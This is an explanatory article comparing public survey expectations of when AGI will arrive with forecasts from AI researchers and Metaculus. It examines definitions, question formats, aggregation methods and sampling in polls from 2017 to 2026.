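# When the public expects AGI, compared with expert forecasts

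## What does it mean to say that the public expects AGI by a certain date?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a common name for AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Pollsters have asked the public when they expect it, and the answers are hard to reconcile. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports a survey of 1,099 US adults in which the median answer was two years. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a Swedish survey from a year later in which 71.6% of respondents said AI would never do all jobs as well as humans.

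Swedes may be more sceptical than Americans, but the two teams also described different machines, asked for the date in different forms and treated the answer "never" differently. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of opinion research, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame a question, whom they sample and when. The same is true of surveys of AI researchers and forecasters, so anyone comparing their dates with the public's has to check the framing, sample and timing of both.

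### What the machine has to do

Pauketat and colleagues did not define "AGI", "human-level AI" or "superintelligence" for respondents to AIMS, a repeated survey by the Sentience Institute, a US nonprofit. *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* explains that the institute wanted a baseline of how people understand these words unprompted, and that experts have no agreed definitions either. The answers therefore record what the words suggest to people and are a poor guide to what people think about any particular ability. In the summer of 2023, someone who took "general" to mean a chatbot that can talk about any subject could reasonably have answered that AGI was two years away or already here.

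Other researchers wrote definitions. *High-level machine intelligence*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, reports a 2018 poll of 2,000 Americans and a smaller 2017 pilot. AI Impacts runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public. Its definition of AGI is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

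| Term | Who used it | Work the machine must be able to do | How well | Limit on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | Pauketat and colleagues | Undefined | Undefined | None |
| Human-level AI | GovAI, 2017 pilot | Tasks and decisions in general | As well as the average human | None |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | GovAI, 2018 poll | Almost all economically relevant tasks | Better than the median human | None |
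| HLMI | AI Impacts | Every task | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers |
| Full automation of labor | AI Impacts | Every occupation | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers |
| AGI | Forecasting Research Institute | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than a professional who outdoes nine in ten colleagues | At most five times the cost of human labor |
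| No special term | Fors Connolly and colleagues | All types of jobs | As well as humans | None |

Whether a system counts as AGI or HLMI depends on the survey's definition. Suppose a company sells software that does all desk work better than nearly every professional, at a modest price, but no robot can yet fix a boiler or nurse a patient. The software is AGI by LEAP's definition, but it falls short of what the Swedish respondents had to imagine and of HLMI as AI Impacts defines it, because both include physical work. Now suppose machines can do everything, but cost twenty times a human wage. They meet the 2018 American definition of HLMI, but their cost rules them out under both expert panels' definitions.

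The examples in a definition can also influence how people interpret it. The 2018 American respondents read that HLMI would handle "subtle common-sense questions such as those that travel agents would ask", which may have made the threshold sound fairly near.

AI Impacts asks about HLMI and full automation of labor separately, though they look like the same milestone. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could do every occupation. AI Impacts' later analysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recommends pooling the answers to both questions.

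AI Impacts tells researchers answering its HLMI question to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to assume that science continues without major disruption. They are therefore estimating when such machines could exist, which may be well before employers use them. Writers who cite the survey sometimes overlook this distinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models, describes full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's term is "fully automatable", which concerns what machines could do.

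Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Fors Connolly and colleagues also asked about superintelligence, but they specified machines "beyond human control". A respondent who expected superintelligence to remain under human control would have had to answer no.

### Four ways of asking for a date

The simplest method is to ask for a number of years. Pauketat and colleagues asked respondents to guess "how many years from now" the first AGI would be created. The count starts on the day of the interview, so an answer of two years meant 2025 to somebody responding in 2023. If people give the same answer in a later poll, they now expect AGI at a later date. A single number also can't express uncertainty. Someone who thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in three years or never still has to give one answer.

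Other pollsters offer a choice of periods. Fors Connolly and colleagues first asked whether AI would or would not lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans. They then asked those who said it would to choose among six periods, from less than one year to more than 20. This is easy to answer, but it gives only a range for each person, and the last range has no upper limit. The opening yes-or-no question matters more, because someone who thinks there is a 40% chance of such machines will probably say they won't come, and be counted with people who think there is no chance at all. The 71.6% who answered "never" therefore did not all rule it out.

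Asking for probabilities lets people express doubt, provided they are comfortable with percentages. In 2018, GovAI asked respondents how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 50 years, and AI Impacts asks half of the researchers it surveys the same question for 10, 20 and 40 years. Some people who answer 50% may only mean that they have no idea. The pollster also has to work out a date from a few probabilities.

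The reverse method is to fix the probabilities and ask for the years. The Forecasting Research Institute asks LEAP panelists for the years by which they see a 25%, a 50% and a 75% chance of AGI. AI Impacts uses 10%, 50% and 90% for the other half of the researchers it surveys. The 50% year is the respondent's central estimate, and the spread shows how sure they are. A forecaster who answers 2032, 2045 and 2080 is much less certain than one who answers 2043, 2045 and 2047, although both would have answered 2045 if asked for one year. Because AI Impacts splits its sample, it can measure how much the form of the question changes the answers.

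### From many answers to one date

Most polls report a median date, with half the respondents naming an earlier date and half a later one. A mean would be misleading because a few answers of "1,000 years" would pull it far into the future.

The median date depends on how the pollster treats people who say "never". If "never" counts as later than any date, the median is "never" when most people give that answer. If the pollster leaves those people out, the result is a conditional median, which describes only the respondents who think AGI will happen. Pauketat and colleagues left them out, but the Sentience Institute's press release on the results, *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT* (2023), gives the two-year figure without that condition. The poll supports a narrower statement, that the median was two years among Americans who expected AGI at all.

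Fors Connolly and colleagues kept "never" in the base for their percentages because, they explain, it is a legitimate view of the future and not a missing answer. Their published figures allow a recount by the American rule. About 28% of the Swedes who answered expected machines to match humans at all jobs, so the median of that group is at roughly the 14th percentile of everyone who answered, ordered from earliest to latest. Some 13% chose periods of up to ten years, and nearly 7% more chose 11 to 15 years, which puts the group's median early in the 11-to-15-year band, or around 2035. The survey's median is therefore "never" if everyone who answered is counted, and about 2035 if only those who expect machines to match humans are counted. Even 2035 is much further away than two years, so the counting rule explains only part of the gap between the polls.

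LEAP's AGI question has the condition built into it. Panelists first give the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. They then assume that this happens and say when. (Strictly, then, they are forecasting a majority opinion among their colleagues as well as a technology.) The two answers combine by multiplication:

chance of AGI by a given year = chance of AGI before 2100 × chance of AGI by that year, if it comes before 2100

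If a panelist gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving this century and names 2060 as the median year conditional on its arrival, their overall chance of AGI by 2060 is half of 60%, or 30%, not 50%. The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 83%, which happens after the last of the three years the panelist gave.

AI Impacts has a more elaborate way of combining answers, which GovAI also applied to its 2018 poll. Each respondent has supplied three points, such as 10% in ten years, 30% in 20 and 50% in 40. The analyst fits a smooth rising curve through them (a gamma cumulative distribution, which has two adjustable parameters), repeats this for everyone, and averages the curves:

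F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

Fᵢ(t) is the probability that respondent i gives to HLMI existing within t years. The group's date is the year in which the average of Fᵢ(t) across respondents passes 50%. This average can differ from the median respondent's view. If three people put the chance by 2040 at 90%, 30% and 10%, the median is 30% and the average is 43%. The method also assumes that every respondent's probability eventually approaches 100%, because every gamma curve does. Even a respondent who thinks HLMI may never come gets such a curve, though it rises very slowly.

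Two smaller groups can also shift a result. People who believe that AGI already exists are in effect answering zero years, so the median is earlier if they are counted than if they are dropped. People who don't know are usually left out, which amounts to assuming that they would have answered like everyone else. In Sweden, 1,026 people returned the survey, but the percentages for human-level machines are based on the 938 who gave a usable answer to that question.

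### Who answers

Of these groups, only a nationally representative sample can show what a country's adults expect. Fors Connolly and colleagues drew 4,046 Swedes at random, and about a quarter replied. Pauketat and colleagues recruited through commercial survey panels, then weighted the answers to match the US census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. Weighting corrects only for measured traits, and people interested in AI may be more willing to fill in a survey about it. With around 1,000 respondents, the sampling error is roughly three percentage points, which is small compared with the differences that question wording can make. Most respondents have no special knowledge of AI, and many may never have thought about the date before being asked.

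Opt-in platforms, where people sign up to take studies for pay, are cheaper and quicker. In late 2024, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis gave the AIMS questions to 1,510 Americans on one such platform, Prolific, and to a census-matched sample of 1,099 (*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, 2026). The Prolific users resembled the population in age and sex, but the two samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions. Among the Prolific users, 64% had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the matched sample. Demographic differences explained little of the gap in attitudes, so reweighting by demographics would not have removed it.

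AI researchers know what current systems can do and where they fail. AI Impacts surveys thousands of them, though only about 15% of those it contacted in 2023 took part. Training in building and studying AI doesn't necessarily make them good at forecasting, and a date for full automation also depends on things like the cost of robots. LEAP surveys a smaller and broader group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 chosen experts from industry, academia and elsewhere who answer new questions every month, so researchers can track how the same people's views change.

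Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in geopolitical tournaments. They are used to thinking in probabilities, and their record is evidence of good general judgement. But those tournaments mostly concern events a few months or years away, and nobody has a record of predicting AGI. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

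Forecasting sites such as Metaculus pool the predictions of whoever chooses to take part. Their estimates change from day to day, so they reflect a new model much sooner than an annual survey could. Each question has written rules for deciding when the event has happened, but those rules can differ a good deal from what most people mean by AGI. The Sentience Institute criticizes Metaculus for this, and adds that it is unclear what incentive Metaculus users have to be accurate.

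## What do AI researchers and forecasters expect?

In the 2023 edition of ESPAI, AI researchers as a group put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 50%. Forecasters on Metaculus expect AGI much sooner. In late 2026, their median answer to *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* was 15 April 2030.

The researchers' forecast is three years old, but the 2023 survey it comes from still appears to be the most recent large one, and Sarma and colleagues treated it as such in early 2026. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the project, wrote in July 2025 that the results "should be out soon", in a reply to AlexChalk's forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). That October, AI Impacts published an FAQ on its methods but no results.

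### Researchers' dates before ChatGPT

For half a century, researchers have been predicting when AI will match human intelligence. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list the group updated until 2024, begins with a 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists, whose median estimate was that a machine with adult human intelligence was 50 years away.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013, including people at a conference on AGI, members of the Greek AI association and leading AI researchers. They asked when machines would be able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The groups' median dates for a 50% chance ranged from 2040 for the AGI conference group to 2050 for the Greek group, though only 26 Greek members answered, a tenth of those invited. AI Impacts warns that people who work on AGI probably lean towards early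 dates, because optimists are more likely to enter the field and because people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take.

The first ESPAI followed in May and June 2016. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, invited all 1,634 authors they could contact from two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. Their combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years, or by 2061. This is later than Müller and Bostrom's range, but it doesn't show that researchers had become more pessimistic, because Grace and her co-authors had made Müller and Bostrom's definition stricter by requiring machines to beat people at every task and cost less.

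AI Impacts repeated the survey between June and August 2022. 738 researchers took part, a response rate of 17%, and the 50% date was 2060, one year earlier than in the survey six years before. Most surveys by other teams in between gave similar dates. GovAI's 2019 survey of machine learning researchers gave 2059, and a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh gave 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among robotics experts. A 2018 survey of AI conference attendees and authors gave a later date, 2074.

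The individual forecasts behind these dates vary widely. *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (Roser, 2023) charts 356 individual answers from the 2022 survey. Many researchers expected human-level AI within a few decades, some thought it would take far longer, and a few thought it would never come. Nine in ten gave a date within the next 100 years.

Forecasts also varied with where researchers had studied. In 2016, those with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with one from North America. The gap between the two regions appeared again in 2022 and 2023. Seniority and citation counts did not predict a researcher's date, so there is little sign that less accomplished researchers gave the early dates or that people who had fallen behind gave the late ones.

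### The 2023 survey

AI Impacts asked again in October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT appeared. It contacted authors from six publication venues instead of two, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues averaged the respondents' probability curves, as in the earlier editions. The average reached 10% in 2027, 50% in 2047 and 90% in 2186. This wide range reflects both disagreement between researchers and each researcher's own uncertainty.

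The 50% date had moved 13 years closer since the summer of 2022. This doesn't seem to be because AI Impacts reached a different kind of researcher by adding four venues, since Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the two original conferences held very similar opinions to the full sample. People with a special interest in the question don't seem to have dominated the survey either, as only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. People who ignored the invitation may still have had different views.

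The question's form mattered more than the choice of venues. Researchers who gave years for fixed probabilities put the 50% point 17 years away, around 2040, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away, around 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two. Even 34 years is shorter than the 37 years that both forms together had produced in 2022, so the move towards earlier dates doesn't depend on how AI Impacts asked the question.

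Researchers changed their minds much less about particular tasks. AI Impacts asked about the same 32 tasks in 2022 and 2023, including folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel. On average, the expected dates became one year earlier, though for 11 of the tasks they became later. A forecast for 37 years away can shift by more years than a forecast for ten years away, but that can't account for all of the difference. Many researchers seem to have changed their general outlook more than their view of what AI would do next.

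### Tasks by 2047, occupations by 2116

In the same survey, AI Impacts also asked 774 respondents about full automation of labor. Their combined forecast gave it a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later than HLMI. The gap was about 75 years in the 2016 survey and 104 years in the 2022 survey, so it isn't unique to one sample.

The two dates are hard to reconcile because occupations are made up of tasks. The gap is even stranger given that the median respondent also gave roughly even odds to the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years.

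Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what caused the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. Respondents asked about full automation first had to estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, so they reached the main question with a very hard case in mind. Respondents to the HLMI question did not go through these steps and may have pictured more ordinary work. Only the HLMI respondents were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. A researcher who worries about war or economic collapse might therefore give a later date for full automation, though the worry would have to be very strong to add 69 years.

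The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours offers another possible explanation in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, which is that respondents may imagine people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, even when AI is better at every task. AI Impacts told respondents to ignore jobs in which being human is itself an advantage, so this explanation works only if many overlooked the instruction. 80,000 Hours adds that respondents may not have thought carefully about the questions.

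Some evidence favors the earlier date. AI Impacts also asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they began working in it. If progress continues at the same rate, the median area will get there in 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. But this calculation covers only areas that AI researchers already work in, not jobs that nobody has tried to automate.

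The researchers gave lower odds when asked about their own profession. According to 80,000 Hours, the median respondent saw a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033 and a 10% chance by 2043. Those estimates are hard to reconcile with a 50% chance of machines that do every task better than people by 2047.

Comparing the public with "the experts" therefore means choosing between two dates from one survey, and the choice can reverse the result. If a poll found that the public's median date was 2070, that would be 23 years later than the experts' date for HLMI but 46 years earlier than their date for full automation. The poll's wording is the best guide to which comparison is fair. For example, the Swedish question about "all types of jobs" is closer to full automation than to HLMI.

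### What Metaculus users are forecasting

Barnett (2020) opened the Metaculus question on when AGI will be publicly announced in August 2020. A system that a company kept secret would not count. To qualify, a single system must pass a two-hour conversation test in which a judge tries to expose it as a machine. It must also have expert knowledge of many fields and enough robotic skill to assemble a model car from instructions.

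80,000 Hours criticises this definition as too strict about robotics, which is behind other parts of AI. Software could transform office work and still fail because it can't build the car. 80,000 Hours also considers the definition too lenient, because it doesn't require a system to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas. A system might pass every test and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

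Metaculus also has an easier question about "weakly general" AI, which people sometimes mistake for the main one. Its tests include the maths section of the SAT (an American university entrance test) and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023) based its headline on this easier question. At the time, the forecast for the harder one was October 2031.

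For the harder question, 80,000 Hours reports that the median forecast in 2020 was about 50 years away, or roughly 2070. The Decoder reported a median of mid-2057 in early spring 2022. Roser found it at 2040 in November 2022, and by spring 2023 it was October 2031.

The Metaculus median then stopped getting earlier. It was April 2030 around the start of 2025, slipped to October 2033 by October 2025, and was still in 2033 in February 2026. Around the summer of 2026 it was 8 November 2030, with a 25% chance of AGI before late March 2028 and a 25% chance of it after October 2036. The most recent forecast, 15 April 2030, is only a year and a half earlier than the one from spring 2023. Over the same period, the expected wait shrank from about eight and a half years to less than three and a half, mainly because time passed.

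Metaculus users are not typical forecasters. 80,000 Hours thinks they are unusually interested in AI, and other groups have given very different answers to the same question. In 2022, 33 superforecasters in a tournament on existential risk gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters who had studied AI more closely, gave about a 28% chance by 2030. Some of the difference may come from the year between the two forecasts, and some from who chooses to study AI.

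Superforecasters' answers also depend on the wording of the question. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that in a follow-up survey to the same tournament, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labor, or a comparably profound transformation of the economy. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also expected AGI much later than Metaculus forecasters did, with medians of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming that AGI arrives this century.

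### What moved before ChatGPT and what moved after

The Metaculus median fell by about 26 years between early spring 2022 and spring 2023, and about 17 years of that drop came before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Roser links a drop of about a decade in spring 2022 to several breakthroughs that came faster than many people had expected. Readers commenting on Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023) noted that the median had moved later throughout 2021 before sharply reversing. The possible triggers they mentioned included Google's language model PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2.

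New participants may explain part of that early fall. The forecast for the easier question dropped by six years in April 2022, and readers of *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022) pointed out that the number of forecasters had grown from 284 to 354 in a month. If the newcomers expected AGI sooner, the median could fall without anyone changing their mind. But some people did change their minds before ChatGPT. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy who had estimated the arrival of transformative AI from trends in computing, moved her median from 2050 to 2040 during 2022.

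The researchers shortened their timelines later than Metaculus users did. When they answered ESPAI in the summer of 2022, PaLM and DALL-E 2 were already public, but their date for HLMI was still 2060. Metaculus users were at 2040 by that November, so the two groups were about 20 years apart before ChatGPT was released. The researchers' date didn't become substantially earlier until the 2023 survey. ChatGPT, the more capable GPT-4 and two widely publicised open letters about the dangers of AI all appeared between the two surveys, so the surveys can't show how much each one affected the researchers' date.

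The forecast date for full automation moved from 2136 in 2016 to 2164 in 2022, then to 2116 in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. The 2023 date is 48 years earlier than the 2022 date, but only 20 years earlier than the 2016 date.

The ESPAI dates below are the years in which the group's average probability reaches 50%, and the others are medians.

| Group | Date asked | Definition | 50% date or median |
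|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's four groups | 2012–2013 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 to 2050 |
| ESPAI researchers | May–June 2016 | HLMI | 2061 |
| ESPAI researchers | June–August 2022 | HLMI | 2060 |
| ESPAI researchers | October 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
| ESPAI researchers | October 2023 | Full automation of labor | 2116 |
| Metaculus users | November 2022 | AGI, including robotics | 2040 |
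| Metaculus users | February 2026 | AGI, including robotics | 2033 |
| Metaculus users | Late 2026 | AGI, including robotics | April 2030 |

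## What did people expect before ChatGPT?

Before ChatGPT, lay people expected human-level machines much sooner than experts did, at least in the first two studies to compare them. In early 2017, readers of a news website gave a median date of 2039, while AI experts answering the same question gave 2061. In June 2018, a representative sample of Americans gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2026, 35 years earlier than the date from the 2016 ESPAI.

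Both comparisons are somewhat flawed. The computer scientist Toby Walsh asked everyone the same question in his 2017 survey, but the readers who took part were volunteers. The political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe had a much better sample in their 2018 poll for GovAI, but they compared the public's answers with those of researchers who had been asked about a more capable machine.

### Walsh's readers and experts

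*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) reports answers from 200 authors at two leading AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of *The Conversation*, a website where academics write for the general public. They answered between 20 January and 5 February 2017.

Respondents first judged whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation in the next two decades, then estimated when HLMI would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing. Walsh used Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI, which requires a computer to match a typical person in most professions. For each probability, respondents chose one of six dates between 2025 and 2100, "after 2100" or "never". Walsh estimated the medians by interpolating between the dates.

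| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Readers | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

At the 50% mark, the AI experts expected to wait 44 years, twice as long as the readers. The experts' 90% dates are rough because the last date they could choose was 2100. The groups were closer on jobs. On average, the readers thought 36.5 of the 70 occupations were at risk, compared with 31.1 for the AI experts and 29.0 for the robotics experts. People who expected HLMI early also tended to think more occupations were at risk, so the dates seem to reflect a general view of AI rather than random guesses.

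Walsh concluded that public expectations might need dampening, but the readers were not representative of any country's public. Of these readers, 85% had a degree, 40% reported an income of $100,000 or more, and over a third lived in Australia. They had also chosen to read an article about AI and then fill in a survey about it.

The article may have influenced the readers who took the survey. Walsh wrote it, and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reposted the text. It opens with a program beating some of the world's best poker players, lists other games that people had lost to machines, and cites an Oxford estimate that 47% of US jobs were at risk from automation within two decades, then links to the survey. Walsh recruited the experts separately, so most of them had presumably not just read the article. The article includes some cautions, such as that the program could only play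 two-player poker, but a reader who finished it was probably more impressed by AI than before.

The size of the gap also depends on which experts Walsh's readers are compared with. The readers' median was decades earlier than that of mainstream AI researchers, but only a year earlier than that of Müller and Bostrom's respondents, who included many AGI enthusiasts. Those respondents answered a question with the same definition in 2012 and 2013, and their overall median was 2040. Walsh suspected that it was this early because many of them were attending a conference on AGI.

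### What Americans said in 2018

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe a sample that represents the public much better. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,387 American adults between 6 and 14 June 2018 and selected 2,000 of them to match the population on gender, age, race and education. It then weighted their answers, also taking account of region and how people had voted in 2016.

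Respondents read GovAI's definition of HLMI as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The definition excluded tasks that law or culture reserves for people, such as serving on a jury. Respondents then used a slider to show how likely they thought HLMI was to exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. The median answers were 54% for 2028, 70% for 2038 and 88% for 2068.

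| Respondents | In 10 years | In 20 years | In 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 adults, 2018 | 54% | 70% | 88% |
| Without a computing or engineering degree | 54% | 70% | 88% |
| With a computing or engineering degree | 50% | 70% | 73% |
| Pilot survey, July 2017 | 44% | 62% | 83% |

The 195 people with a degree in computer science or engineering were slightly more cautious than the rest of the public about the next ten years and clearly more cautious about the next 50. They were still much closer to the rest of the public than to AI researchers, although many of these graduates may never have worked with AI. Grace and colleagues reported that in 2016, researchers as a group saw only a 10% chance of HLMI within nine years.

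### How three answers become a date

The 2016 ESPAI result was a date, so Zhang and Dafoe had to convert the public's probabilities into a date too. They used the same method as Grace and colleagues, fitting a gamma curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves.

Suppose a respondent puts the chance of HLMI at 50% in 10 years, 70% in 20 years and 97.5% in 50 years. The computer adjusts the gamma curve's two parameters to make this sum as small as possible:

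[G(10) − 0.50]² + [G(20) − 0.70]² + [G(50) − 0.975]²

G(t) is the curve's height after t years, so each bracket is the distance between the curve and one of the answers. One curve that fits well has heights of 49%, 74% and 96% at the three points. It reaches 50% after a little more than ten years, so this person's 50% date is about 2028.

The average of all the respondents' curves passed 50% in 2026, which is consistent with the mean raw answer of 54% for 2028.

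The 2026 date is only a rough estimate. Zhang and Dafoe didn't ask about any year before 2028, so the date depends on the shape they assumed for the curves over the first ten years. It is also sensitive to small changes in the answers, because the mean answer rose by only about 1.6 percentage points a year between 2028 and 2038. If everyone had answered ten points lower, the public's 50% date would have been around 2032, still almost 30 years earlier than the researchers'.

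### Does the definition explain the gap?

In the 2016 ESPAI, HLMI had to do every task and cost less than human workers. The public was asked about a machine that only had to do almost all tasks, at any cost. That machine is easier to build, so the public should expect it sooner even if they agree with the experts about AI progress.

Zhang and Dafoe acknowledged the difference but doubted that it explained their result, because the gap seemed too large and Americans in their 2017 pilot had also given early dates.

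The size of the gap is a weak argument, because definitions can move experts' dates by decades, as they did with HLMI and full automation of labor. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) tested something closer to the difference between "almost all" and "every". It surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and received 164 complete responses. The median respondent saw a 50% chance that within 25 years AI could do 90% of the tasks people are paid for. For 99% of tasks, the median was 50 years.

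The pilot doesn't support the argument well either. Zhang and Dafoe ran it on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and wrote that it used the definition from the 2016 researcher survey. Zhang repeated this in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). But the wording GovAI published describes computer systems that operate "with the intelligence of an average human being". Such systems don't have to do every task, outperform people or cost less than a worker. That standard is much easier to meet than the researchers' definition, and arguably easier than the 2018 poll's. The pilot therefore can't show how the public would have answered the researchers' question.

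Zhang was more cautious elsewhere in the interview, saying that the researchers' higher bar "might have caused some difference". In late 2019 the team surveyed researchers again, as planned, with a more comparable question. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) defined HLMI as machines that can together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do them. This is nearly the definition given to the public, though the median paid worker is slightly harder to outperform than the median human. The 289 researchers whose forecasts were used gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by about 2060, 34 years after the public's 50% date.

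This is much better evidence for Zhang and Dafoe's argument than their pilot. It also addresses the possible objection that the public had to give probabilities for fixed years. Zhang and colleagues asked researchers the question in two forms, and those who gave probabilities for fixed years expected HLMI later than the others. Matching the form of the question as well as the definition would therefore have widened the gap.

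The survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggests a smaller gap. Its 25-year answer for 90% of tasks points to 2043, 17 years after the public's date. But all respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, which tends to produce earlier dates, and 45 of the 164 came from a conference on human-level AI, whose attendees were more optimistic than the others. Based on this survey, the definition could explain up to half of the original 35-year gap, while the 2019 survey suggests that it explains very little.

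Walsh's survey is also evidence that differing definitions don't explain the whole gap, because readers and experts saw the same definition and still gave dates 22 years apart. The two groups could have interpreted it differently, though. In the interview, Zhang suggested that the public might have a different idea of what AI is.

### How much of the 54% means "no idea"?

The slider had seven bands, and Zhang and Dafoe recorded each answer as a single number, such as 50% for anything from 40% to 60% and 70% for anything from 60% to 80%. The median was 54%, which is odd because no band was recorded as that number.

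The explanation appears to be the people who said they didn't know. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* gives the full breakdown for the ten-year question:

| Chance of HLMI in ten years | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Below 40% | 27% |
| 40–60%, "equally likely as unlikely" | 20% |
| Above 60% | 39% |
| Don't know | 13% |

Zhang and Dafoe replaced each "don't know" with the average of the other answers, which was 54%. When all 2,000 answers are sorted, these replacements fall between the 50% and 70% answers, and the median is among them. The poll's best-known number therefore seems to be the value they filled in for people who gave no forecast. Among people who gave one, the median is in the 40–60% band.

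This changes the result by only a few points, but an answer of around 50% is hard to interpret, because "Equally likely as unlikely" is a natural choice for someone who has never thought about the question. If everyone who chose it meant "no idea" and is left out along with the "don't knows", the average of the remaining answers is 55%. That is almost the same as before, so the fifty-fifty answers alone did not create the early date.

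Uncertainty may have affected the other answers too. Earlier in the survey, the same people had used the same scale to rate the chance that each of 15 global risks would harm at least a tenth of the world's population within ten years. They gave an average of 49% for the use of weapons of mass destruction, 50% for the spread of infectious disease and 54% for water crises. All 15 averages were between 45% and 69%, and the 54% for HLMI is well within that range. It seems more likely that many people gave a middling number to any large event they found hard to judge than that they had separate reasons for thinking each one about as likely as not. If so, the 54% for HLMI is weak evidence of what they thought about AI, and so is the 2026 date, which depends heavily on it.

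The answers for 50 years ahead are harder to explain as people choosing the middle of the scale, since 41% of respondents chose the highest band, a chance of more than 95%, and only 7% put the chance below 40%. Some increase over time was inevitable, because anyone who thinks HLMI might exist in ten years should think it at least as likely in 50. But researchers in the 2016 ESPAI gave only about even odds over a similar period, though for a more capable machine. The poll is therefore better evidence that Americans were confident HLMI would come within their own or their children's lifetimes than that they expected it by 2026.

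## How did American expectations change after ChatGPT?

Americans' answers changed only a little when researchers asked them the same question before and after ChatGPT. On average, they put the chance of sentient AI within 100 years at 60% in late 2021 and 64% in spring 2023. In a second pair of surveys, Americans were more confident after ChatGPT that AGI can be built, but the researchers had to change polling platforms between the two.

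The best-known result from 2023, a median of two years until AGI, is a single measurement and can't show change. Comparing 2023 results with older polls that used different wording doesn't help much either. In 2018, GovAI's respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2026. In 2023, the median answer for "human-level AI" in the AIMS supplement was five years, or 2028. The two polls described different machines and asked for the date in different ways, which is a more likely explanation for the later date than a change in Americans' expectations after ChatGPT.

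### Sentient AI in 2021, 2023 and 2024

The main AIMS survey is about sentience, defined as the capacity for good and bad experiences, such as happiness and suffering. This is different from AGI, since a machine could do every office job without feeling anything, and someone might believe that a fairly simple robot has feelings. The survey is still useful here because its first two waves, one before ChatGPT's release and one after, used almost identical questions.

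Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis surveyed 1,232 US adults in November and December 2021 for *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (2022), and 1,169 in April and May 2023 for their 2023 report of the same name. They ran a third wave in November and December 2024. Each time they asked whether any existing robots or AIs are sentient, whether AI could ever be sentient, how likely sentient AI is within 100 years, and how many years away it is.

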